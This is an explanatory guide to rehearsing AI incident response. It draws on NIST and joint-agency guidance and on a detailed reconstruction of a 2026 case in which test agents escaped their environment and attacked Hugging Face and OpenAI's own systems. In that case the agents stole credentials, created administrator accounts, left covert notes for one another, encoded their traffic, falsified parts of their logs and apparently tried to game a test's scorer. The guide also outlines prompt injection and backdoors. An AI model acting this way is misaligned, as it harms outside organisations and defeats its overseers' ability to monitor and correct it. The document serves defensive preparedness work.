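# Incident-response exercises for AI systems: detection, containment, evidence preservation and restoration of trusted operation

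## What an AI incident is and how response to one is rehearsed

In an incident-response exercise, staff rehearse what they would do if something went wrong with their organisation's computer systems. They work through an invented emergency, or a copy of a real one, while observers note what they spot, what they decide and how long each step takes. Organisations have long held such exercises for cyberattacks and power failures, and some now hold them for AI incidents. An AI incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system, or the system fails or acts outside its limits, so that a person has to intervene. Many of the hardest cases involve agents, which are AI models that work on a task by using software tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment system.

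In one such case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave several agents a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, agents went beyond the challenge and acted on real online projects and people. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source repository and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

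A company's security team would have had little practice with an event like this. Such teams mostly look for signs of intruders, such as a stolen password, an unfamiliar address or malware. Here nobody broke in, because the agents already had permission to use the internet, though not in that way. The same problem exists in ordinary business. A purchasing agent may be allowed to compare offers but not to place orders, yet an order it places from a valid account looks like any other order in the log. The usual first steps of resetting the password, isolating the infected machine and removing the malware don't address the cause.

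### The response cycle

Most of the newer US guidance on AI incidents builds on a general guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), starts by distinguishing events from adverse events, which matters for anyone who sets an alarm threshold. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login. An adverse event has a negative consequence, whatever the cause. The guide takes its definition of an incident from US law, which covers two cases. In the first, something endangers, or is about to endanger, an information system or its data "without lawful authority", whether by exposing the data, corrupting it or making it unavailable. The second is a breach, or an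 imminent threat of a breach, of the law or of an organisation's rules on security and acceptable use.

The response itself has three parts:

- Detect: staff find possible attacks and compromises and analyse them.
- Respond: they act on the incident they have found, which includes setting priorities and limiting the damage.
- Recover: they restore the assets and operations that the incident affected.

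Three broader activities, which Nelson and colleagues call Govern, Identify and Protect, support these parts. They cover policy, knowledge of one's own risks, and safeguards. Continuous improvement sits between the two levels and applies lessons from every activity to all the others.

The previous edition, from 2012, instead used a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, then a review that led back to preparation. Nelson and colleagues explain why they dropped it. Incidents used to be fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so if a team waits until the final review to apply what it has learned, it is too late to help with the current incident.

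The guide also says that an incident-response policy should state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down technology, and that senior leaders may need to approve the most disruptive steps, such as closing a critical service. If an outside provider does part of the work, the contract should specify what the provider may do on its own. This matters more with AI, because a company that rents its model often does not hold the records or have the means to make repairs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem.

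Many organisations turn their procedures into playbooks, each setting out the steps for one type of incident. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation can periodically test or exercise its procedures to check that they are accurate. AI systems give organisations more reason than usual to do this, because most playbooks predate the incidents they would now have to cover.

### Three kinds of AI incident

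NIST began with two categories of AI incident in its workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, one for attacks on AI and one for misuse and malfunction. It then covered agents that exceed their task in a separate document, which makes a third category, the control incident. The three categories differ in cause and in which part of the response is most likely to fail.

One kind of AI incident is an attack on the system by an outsider or a hostile insider. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies, lists several forms in slides on AI incident response. They include data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in the training data), backdoors (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) and model extraction (copying a model, typically by querying it many times). Another form is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page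 or email that the model will read.

With ordinary software, an engineer can often find the altered code and reinstall a clean version. A poisoned model's unwanted behaviour is stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and nobody can reliably identify that behaviour by inspecting them. Reinstalling the same weights brings the fault back, and an older copy helps only if it was saved before the attack. Prompt injection doesn't change the weights, but ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not detect it, according to workshop findings reported by ExecutiveGov.

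**Misuse or malfunction** covers incidents in which a person puts a working system to harmful use or the system fails without an attacker. In-Q-Tel's examples of unintentional failure include unauthorised decisions, discrimination, user error and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually diverges from the data it was trained on. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. A security team may therefore find nothing to investigate.

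Variable output also makes AI incidents harder to investigate. The same model can give different answers under similar conditions, so an investigator who repeats the request may get a good reply. Bugs that engineers cannot reproduce are a nuisance in conventional programs but may be normal in AI systems, so investigators have to rely mostly on records from the time of the failure.

In a **control incident**, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed and that breach the limits set on it, as in the British test runs. Containment, which means stopping further harm before removing the cause, is the weak point here. An agent may have access to a code repository, a cloud account and a mail server at once, so cutting off one computer leaves the other routes open. Participants at the NIST workshop therefore wanted more work on withdrawing credentials and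 on containment that follows an agent's permissions wherever it runs.

The speed of AI agents adds to the difficulty. The identity-security firm BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million commands that coding agents requested over four weeks in response to some 132,000 requests, or nearly ten commands per request. The figures come from a vendor-sponsored article summarised in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*. They describe routine work, not incidents, but they suggest how much an agent can do between a supervisor's checks. NIST's report on the workshop warned that response cycles made for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

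Each of these difficulties can arise in more than one category of incident. Variable output also makes attacks harder to investigate, and an attacker who takes over an agent gets all of its tools. The same event can also fall into different categories for different organizations. If a laboratory's agent breaks into another company's servers, the event is a control incident for the laboratory and an ordinary intrusion for the other company.

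"Control incident" also has a lower threshold than the older phrase "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, used the older phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A control incident may be small and may end before anyone outside the organisation hears of it. Control incidents are therefore more useful for exercises, because responders need to practise on events they are likely to face.

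### The key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, the first joint government guidance on such events. "Super intelligence" (SI) in the title means AI in general. A recent executive order directs US agencies to use the term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

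The guidance stems from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended that NIST add AI incidents to existing response doctrine. More than 400 people took part in NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Members of an AI consortium that NIST runs then commented on the guidance. By the time the guidance came out, several AI companies had disclosed that their models had escaped test environments over the summer.

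It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable SI agents on long-horizon tasks with limited human supervision". The agencies say the practices may also apply to those who deploy such agents. CISA, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, specifically mentioned unreleased agents that run "with reduced safeguards".

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) described the practices as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the closed environments in which developers test models. They are voluntary, but the lawyer Frances M. Green, writing in the National Law Review, expects courts and insurers to treat them as a benchmark of reasonable conduct. Her forecast is plausible because contracts and insurance questionnaires must get their definitions from some source.

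The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The first four closely follow the general response cycle. The fifth makes notification a separate stage, whereas Nelson and colleagues had treated it as part of detection, response and recovery. Under "prepare", the agencies recommend drills and simulations that cover all the later stages, including reporting.

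The definitions may be the most useful part for exercise planners. The agencies define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which at least one agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

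Several consequences follow from the wording:

- The operator need not have written the rule down, because implicit limits count. An agent that invents a false identity to persuade a stranger can breach its limits even if no one thought to forbid it.
- Harm to an outsider is not necessary. An agent that switched off its own monitoring and did nothing more could qualify.
- The event need not involve hacking. The agencies mention unauthorised payments, messages to outside parties and the movement of physical machinery.
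- How serious an action must be to count as "significant" remains open. The agencies leave a common severity score to future work, so an organisation has to fix its own threshold before it can exercise against it.

The agencies also compare their definition with the legal one that Nelson and colleagues use. In a cybersecurity incident the system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source.

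### Who is left out

In a footnote, the agencies classify actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so these actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security vendor Mitiga calls this exclusion a blind spot. He sees another in the monitoring advice, which covers the model, the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools, files and accounts), the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

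His larger complaint is that the agencies wrote for laboratories. He counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and says about half of them reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit. His own tally of incidents is above 80, but he does not explain how he reached it.

Much of this criticism falls outside the agencies' stated purpose, which was to help developers keep their own agents within bounds. A developer whose agent has fallen for a planted instruction is dealing with an attack, for which older practices exist and which NIST plans to cover in a revision of its general guide. An organisation that someone else's agent breaks into can already use the general guide. CISA (2026) and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had issued separate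 advice in May for companies that deploy agents. The October practices do cover credentials to some extent, since Green's summary includes the advice to revoke any that an agent has accessed.

The criticism does hold for the first hours. A responder who sees an agent copying files at night does not know whether a planted instruction set it off. The BeyondTrust specialist whose argument Lebanon24 summarised says that the agent's intention is often unknown at that moment, but that the investigator does have an identity, a set of permissions and a list of actions. Both critics work for firms that sell security products, and their remedies are close to what they sell, but the observation is sound. The worry about victims also has some independent support. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that when Anthropic traced three cases in which its models had reached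 real systems during tests, two of the organisations it managed to contact had not noticed.

The opening steps of a playbook (stop the agent, withdraw its access, save the records) should be the same whichever kind of incident it turns out to be. In an exercise, the scenario writers should withhold the cause until participants can work it out from the evidence. A team told at the outset that it faces a "control incident" gets no practice at diagnosis, which is one of the harder parts of the job.

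Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) approaches incidents from the perspective of organisations that use AI. In its AI-IRS framework, it assumes that incidents are inevitable, so organisations need to detect them and limit their damage as well as try to prevent them. Japan AISI argues that existing frameworks, including NIST's, do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or with abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. It therefore assesses an AI system on observability (whether staff can see what the system is doing) and controllability (whether they can contain it).

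Japan AISI also considers the risk of overreaction, since an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may end up suspending everything. Its intended readers are senior managers, response teams and policymakers, and it says it is not offering a list of best practices. An exercise can test the two criteria by asking whether the team could see which actions the agent took and whether it could stop that agent without stopping the rest.

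### Four types of exercise

An organization cannot answer those questions from a written plan or a completed audit. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives an example of a response that stalls even though detection worked. An analyst spots a compromised account but does not know who can approve disabling it. The manager responsible for the service wants to know what the shutdown would interrupt. Meanwhile, the notice to a federal partner goes out without the technical evidence the partner needs.

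US emergency managers follow a doctrine, the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), that divides exercises into those where people talk and those where they act. NIST's older guide to exercises for information systems, SP 800-84, makes a similar division. The four types below differ mainly in how much of the response people actually carry out. In the invented case used to illustrate all four, a company's AI purchasing agent starts placing orders that nobody asked for.

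In a **tabletop exercise**, participants sit together and say what they would do as a facilitator reveals a scenario in stages. It is cheap and can be short. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute version in which players make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes how teams at Google role-play emergencies under the name "Wheel of Misfortune", sometimes re-creating past failures of their own systems. A tabletop is good at exposing gaps in authority. For example, the finance director and the head of security might each believe that the other can stop the purchasing agent. It cannot test technical claims. If an engineer says that she would revoke the agent's access within five minutes, the exercise doesn't show whether she could.

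A **drill** tests that one claim. The engineer revokes the access of a test copy of the agent while someone times the process. Timing should continue after she presses the button, until the agent can take no further action, because orders already in a queue may still go through. A drill is easy to repeat, so a team can run it after every change to the system. It doesn't test whether anyone would have noticed the false orders or dared to give the instruction.

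A **functional exercise** is the first type that can test detection and response together. Participants do their real jobs in a simulated or isolated environment, with alerts, logs and telephone calls arriving as they would in a real incident. Staff have to find the odd orders among the normal ones, work out what is happening, stop the agent and save the records, and each handover takes measurable time. The results depend on how closely the environment matches the real system. A replica may lack the forgotten supplier account that the real agent can still use. An AI agent placed in it may also behave differently from one run to the next, so two teams do not necessarily face the same incident.

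A **live exercise** uses the organisation's working systems and real communication channels. HSEEP's nearest equivalent is the full-scale exercise, in which people and equipment actually move, often across several organisations. A company can discover only in a live exercise that stopping the purchasing agent also halts the payroll software that depends on it, or that nobody answers the supplier's emergency number. But a mistaken shutdown interrupts real customers, and an agent that exceeds its part in the exercise can do real damage. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to use AI systems to attack their own controls only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems, and the same limit applies to live exercises. The most dangerous scenarios are therefore the least suitable for live rehearsal, and for those an organisation has to rely on functional exercises and on drills of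 the individual stop mechanisms.

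## How quickly recent AI incidents were detected and contained

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got onto the internet and looked for ways to cheat on the test. Both companies later published detailed accounts, so outsiders can follow this control incident from both the victim's and the operator's side, in places to the minute.

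Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It followed with a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, published an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated what the agents did, but OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it did so as an adviser to OpenAI.

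### The timeline from both sides

Times in the table are in UTC. Most of the Hugging Face times come from the company's technical timeline, which the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The Italian IT company noze gives a fuller summary in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The time of the first data leak and the entries in the right-hand column come from OpenAI.

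| Time (UTC) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | | Agents reach the public internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First agent action that investigators later recover, on a third party's machine | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First leak of internal data from production systems | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after staff cut network access | |
| 16 July | Public disclosure, with the attacker still unknown | |
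| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | | Alert about unusual activity in its own research systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Staff begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Recognises that its agents were probably responsible; blocks new ExploitGym runs |
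| 21 July | | Public statement |
| 29 July | | Shuts down a last, overlooked copy of the model family |

The agents were active inside Hugging Face for about 58 hours, from early Saturday 11 July to the afternoon of Monday 13 July. In its disclosure that Thursday, Hugging Face wrote only that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". This suggests it detected the intrusion on Monday or shortly before. If so, most of the 58 hours passed before detection, and containment took only a small part.

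Hugging Face's two accounts of how it detected the attack differ in emphasis. On 16 July it credited an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals that revealed the attack. In the later timeline, according to noze, it conceded that several security tools had produced signals during the attack but that nobody had raised their priority or connected them in time. The accounts are consistent if the AI system connected the signals late. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

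The attack was already weakening when Hugging Face cut the agents off. METR found that many agents' test runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, so the defenders may not have caused all of the later fall in activity.

OpenAI took much longer to detect its incident. Its agents reached the internet eleven and a half days before the alert of 19 July, which was triggered by agents breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI reports no alert for the attack on Hugging Face.

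OpenAI found the connection almost by accident. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account while investigating. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI had already contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, as a customer asking about its own data. If Hugging Face had the server name by then, comparing technical details in that first conversation could have revealed the link before the agents got deeper into OpenAI's systems.

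OpenAI's staff began to stop the test runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, about eight hours after it was created. An organisation that recorded only the time of the alert would miss these later events.

### Conflicting dates

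Press accounts of the incident disagree on several dates, mostly because the writers were timing different events.

- **The start.** In a post of 28 July, Willison (2026) has the attack run from "Thursday 8th" July. Thursday was the 9th, but 02:28 UTC on the 9th was still the evening of the 8th in the United States. OpenAI also uses 8 July, for its agents' first contact with the internet.
- **The length.** Hugging Face corrected its own wording, according to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The whole recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.
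- **OpenAI's first contact.** Willison's timeline, which he built from a conference talk by OpenAI, puts it under 16 July. In its written report OpenAI gives 17 July, the day after the disclosure, and the written date is the safer one.
- **OpenAI's containment.** The introduction to OpenAI's report dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but its table of events has staff stopping test runs from 17:37 on the 19th. The broader measures, such as blocking the test entirely and cutting network access, came on the 20th.

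Hugging Face and OpenAI still give different times for the agents' activity on the third party's machine. Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full administrator rights to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code that its agents ran there to 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access to 11:34. The companies appear to be describing the same machine, but they worked from different logs. The gap of several hours doesn't change the overall story, but it would matter to anyone trying to establish which safeguards were active when. Exercise teams can avoid some of this confusion by keeping their log in a single time zone and agreeing beforehand which event they will measure times from.

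### What the investigators had to work with

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that agents took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of roughly 163 an hour. On 11 July, noze reports, the agents took 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so investigators had to find the few that had done damage.

Much of the record of the Hugging Face intrusion came from outside the company. The agents had worked from a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer of another company had set up. While Hugging Face's staff were fighting the intrusion, they managed to retrieve some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, and they later matched these against their own records. Few victims could count on getting such logs. An exercise that gives participants a complete log at the start would leave out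 the log retrieval on which this reconstruction depended.

The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. With a plain search, investigators found only a quarter of the secrets they recovered after decoding the traffic.

Hugging Face used AI to analyze this material. Its staff first sent the data to leading commercial models, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze. The analysis meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had not planned for this. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says that AI analysis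 let it do in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face's business rests partly on sharing open models, so it has an interest in this story. However, it did not use the episode to argue against safety filters. It only advised organisations to choose and check, before an incident, a model that can run on their own machines. Staff can test this with little effort in a drill by giving the model they intend to use a sample of old attack data and seeing whether it refuses.

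A threat-intelligence team found more evidence by chance while monitoring public repositories. According to its account in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the team noticed two repositories that the agents were using for storage and saved 510 of the 544 files and other objects it found there. These cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, but they are evidence from outside the two companies involved.

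OpenAI had far more material because it held the agents' own records. METR's team studied about 1,300 trajectories (step-by-step records of individual agents' runs) and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged without permission. The team counted roughly 1,200 agents in these exchanges, about 700 of which joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

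The records were not fully trustworthy either. Agents had successfully falsified some passages, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the trajectories METR examined. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, and METR's team had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. Until somebody reconciles the two statements, responders would be wise to check an agent's transcript against logs the agent could not reach.

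The investigators also disagree about the agents' aim. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, while METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both companies had stopped the attack long before METR published, so responders had to act without a settled explanation of why the agents were attacking.

### Warnings before the breach

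OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its report describes several:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board on which agents left each other notes. It also saw agents reach the internet when they should not have been able to.
- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an agent probing the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
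- **On 4 July**, heavy agent activity knocked out the internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

The response on 5 July looks competent by ordinary standards. Staff took the service offline, preserved its storage, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running in less than six hours. They also told the vendor about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight UTC.

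The rebuild had addressed the software but left the models unchanged. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when the unauthorised message board existed, and on 8 July agents using that model found a new way to leave notes for one another. Incident-response leaders did not know about the board or understand what it meant. The responders of 27 June had found it, but they handled a single alert and closed it without passing the information on.

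The decision of 27 June is probably the most useful one to rehearse. The on-call staff had correctly worked out what was happening and judged it harmless enough to continue. Security tests are supposed to produce suspicious activity, so warnings during them are easy to dismiss. OpenAI has since reversed the default and expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

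OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right, but the company is judging the system on an incident whose details it already knew. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and nobody acted on an alert on 27 June.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, the second over the American Independence Day weekend and the third just after five on a Sunday morning in California. Agents' test runs continue through weekends and holidays, when fewer of the people who could stop them are at work. In an exercise held on a Tuesday morning with everyone present, an organisation will respond faster than it would at those times.

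### Stopping the models and rebuilding the systems

After OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, shut down six of the agents' running programs and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards, all in the first hours of 20 July. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving the family of internal research models behind most of the attack, and it had locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it.

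On 29 July staff found another checkpoint, or saved copy, from the same family still in light use. They shut it down ten days after the first stop order. A large laboratory may have copies of a model in many different projects, and a little-used one is easy to overlook. An exercise can test for this by including a second, rarely used copy that participants don't know about.

OpenAI then replaced much of the affected infrastructure. It wiped and reinstalled the machines that it knew the agents had compromised, and it started a full rebuild of the following:

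- the compromised cluster, a group of linked computers
- the system that managed its cloud software
- the relational database
- the storage.

It removed the package service from the research environment. It also moved the affected models' checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the copies left in their old locations and began changing their encryption keys.

Hugging Face had less work to do. It rebuilt the compromised machines and closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in. It also replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It checked its published software, found no tampering, and reported the incident to law enforcement.

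The figures for this incident are good for detection and the first stages of containment but much weaker for recovery, because neither company has published what the rebuilding cost or exactly when it was complete.

The known extent of the damage also changed. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customer data. By 27 July it had found that they had accessed five customer datasets connected with the test. OpenAI added in August that the agents had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Anyone who writes a first notice in an exercise should expect to correct it, and the scenario should give them a reason to.

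### Delays in other incidents

Other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI made its public statement ten days after the break-in at Hugging Face. Victims that had not noticed the breach depended on the developer to tell them.

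The Australian Medicare portal was reportedly accessed on 18 June and the government notified on 10 September, 84 days later. Planners should check both dates against a first-hand account before building a scenario on them.

These intervals end at different events. Anthropic's ends with a public announcement, while the Australian one ends with notice to a government. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link on 20 July, nine days after the break-in but on the same day that it found the evidence, so almost all of the delay was in detection. An operator that knew early and kept quiet could have an equally long gap between incident and notification, and those two dates alone would not distinguish the two cases. An exercise should therefore record separately when the team understood that it had affected an outsider and when it told that outsider.

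### Using the cases to plan exercises

Developers and organisations that come under attack can both base exercises on the Hugging Face case. A developer can practise handling an ambiguous alert from a test that is meant to look suspicious, followed by a call from a company it has never dealt with. An organisation under attack can practise responding to an unknown agent when most of the useful logs are on someone else's systems.

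The amount of damage is a poor measure of how well the defenders responded. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent had made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. An agent with the same access that did not use this mode could have deleted real data during the same 58 hours, even if the defenders had responded in exactly the same way.

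The published cases are also not a representative sample. They leave out incidents that nobody noticed, so their average delay is probably shorter than the true average. But companies may also not publish small incidents that they stop within minutes, which would push the published average up. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants developers to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious. Until they do, nobody can calculate a typical time to detect or contain a control incident.

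Both companies in the best-documented case also employ skilled security staff and could run large AI models to read their logs. A hospital or a local council would probably have taken longer. Exercise designers can use the 58 hours at Hugging Face and the five and a half hours between OpenAI's alert and its first stop order to pace a scenario realistically, but these times are a poor basis for judging whether a team passes.

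## Designing and running a realistic scenario

Planners do better to start with a decision their organisation might get wrong and then choose a story, such as the Hugging Face breach. The journalist Hurley interviewed people who run tabletop exercises professionally for IT Brew. Howard Foard, who directs wargaming at the technology company Booz Allen, begins by asking each client why it wants an exercise. A useful answer names a weakness, such as the lack of a strong plan for crisis communications. Brian Donohue of the security firm Daylight Security says most people hold an exercise because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable result.

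A fictional software company has a coding agent that works through bug reports overnight. The agent can read the company's code and search its retrieval store, a collection of internal documents from which the harness picks passages to add to the model's input. One night the agent reads a document in which somebody has planted an instruction, and it starts doing things unrelated to its bug report. The company's managers don't know whether the engineer on call would stop the agent on her own authority or wait for one of them to wake up, so that decision is worth testing.

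### Planning step by step

The planner first turns the decision into an objective that an observer can mark as met or missed. Foard writes separate objectives for technical teams and executives. Technical staff might have to follow their documented procedures while observers note every improvised step. Executives might have to decide whether to pay a ransom and whether the incident is "material", meaning serious enough to report to investors. CYGNVS, which sells an incident-response platform, advises planners to set success criteria beforehand, including response times and whether staff escalate to the right people.

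For the coding agent, the objective could be that the on-call engineer stops it completely within 30 minutes of recognising that it is out of bounds, while the company's other agents keep working. Without the last condition, the engineer could easily pass by switching everything off, an overreaction that Japan AISI warns against. The 30-minute limit is only an example, and a company should set its own based on how much damage its agent could do in that time.

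The planner then needs a map of the system and everything connected to it. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends preparing four things for an AI system before anything goes wrong:

- a catalogue of its non-human identities, such as service accounts, keys and the tokens with which one service acts for another
- a map of its data flows, including training data, retrieval sources and feedback loops
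- a description of how it fails, and of where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour
- a decision tree for containment, which shows what staff can isolate without breaking production and what it would cost to do nothing.

A planner can build a scenario directly from the catalogue and the map. At the software company, the catalogue might show that the agent can read a key that also works on the build server, the machine that turns code into finished programs. The map might show that a supplier's test server accepts uploads from the company. If the mapping reveals a dangerous gap in the real system, the company should close it at once rather than save it for the exercise.

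Once the map is done, the planner writes an account of what the agent did and when, and which logs did or did not record it. Only the controllers, who run the exercise, see this account. Controllers need this detail because participants will ask unexpected questions, such as which machine a request came from, and controllers who improvise answers will eventually contradict their own evidence. An engineer who knows the system should check the account for alerts that the real system could never produce.

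The planner uses the hidden account to write the injects, which are the pieces of information that participants receive at planned moments. Each inject needs a time, a sender, a channel and a wording. A network alert should appear in the alert queue, and a supplier's complaint should come by telephone. Some injects depend on what participants do. If they ask a vendor for its logs, a controller playing the vendor sends the logs after a realistic delay.

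The planner notes beside each inject what a competent team would do, who would do it, and any acceptable alternative. Doing this in advance keeps observers from judging a choice by how it turned out. If the planner cannot think of a useful response to an inject, the inject is either background noise or a mistake.

Participants play their own jobs. Controllers deliver the injects and play outsiders such as suppliers and regulators, while observers record times and offer no help. Another person has the authority to stop the exercise and no other duty that day. The engineer who checked the hidden account cannot play. She may be the person everybody would normally ring, in which case her absence is a useful part of the test. Betsy Soehren Jones of the consultancy West Monroe gets the same effect in her exercises for energy companies by announcing that the chief information officer is stuck in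 a lift.

Finally, the plan needs stopping rules. The exercise should have a fixed end time, and it should stop early if a real incident occurs, an exercise message reaches an outsider or anybody changes a production system. Controllers also need a fallback for early success, because a quick team could otherwise finish in twenty minutes and leave most of the plan untested. Bennet (2026) reports in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* that after one organisation caught and isolated the first attempt by CISA's simulated attackers, the attackers switched to an "assumed breach", in which they start as if they were already inside.

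### Realism without the answer

People in an exercise know that something is about to go wrong, so they treat every odd log entry as a clue. Planners can weaken this effect, though not remove it, by announcing a two-week window instead of an exact date and by mixing the injects into a normal day's logs. They can also word alerts so that participants have to work out the cause themselves. For example, an alert can report that a machine tried to reach an address outside the approved list, rather than that a compromised agent is stealing data.

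Local detail also helps. John Higginson of Palo Alto Networks told Hurley that his team copies the methods of attackers who are active in the client's own sector and region. Donohue starts from how the company stores and uses its data. A control incident has no criminal group whose methods planners could copy, so they have to rely on published cases and, better still, on their own near-misses, which involve the same tools and permissions their staff use every day.

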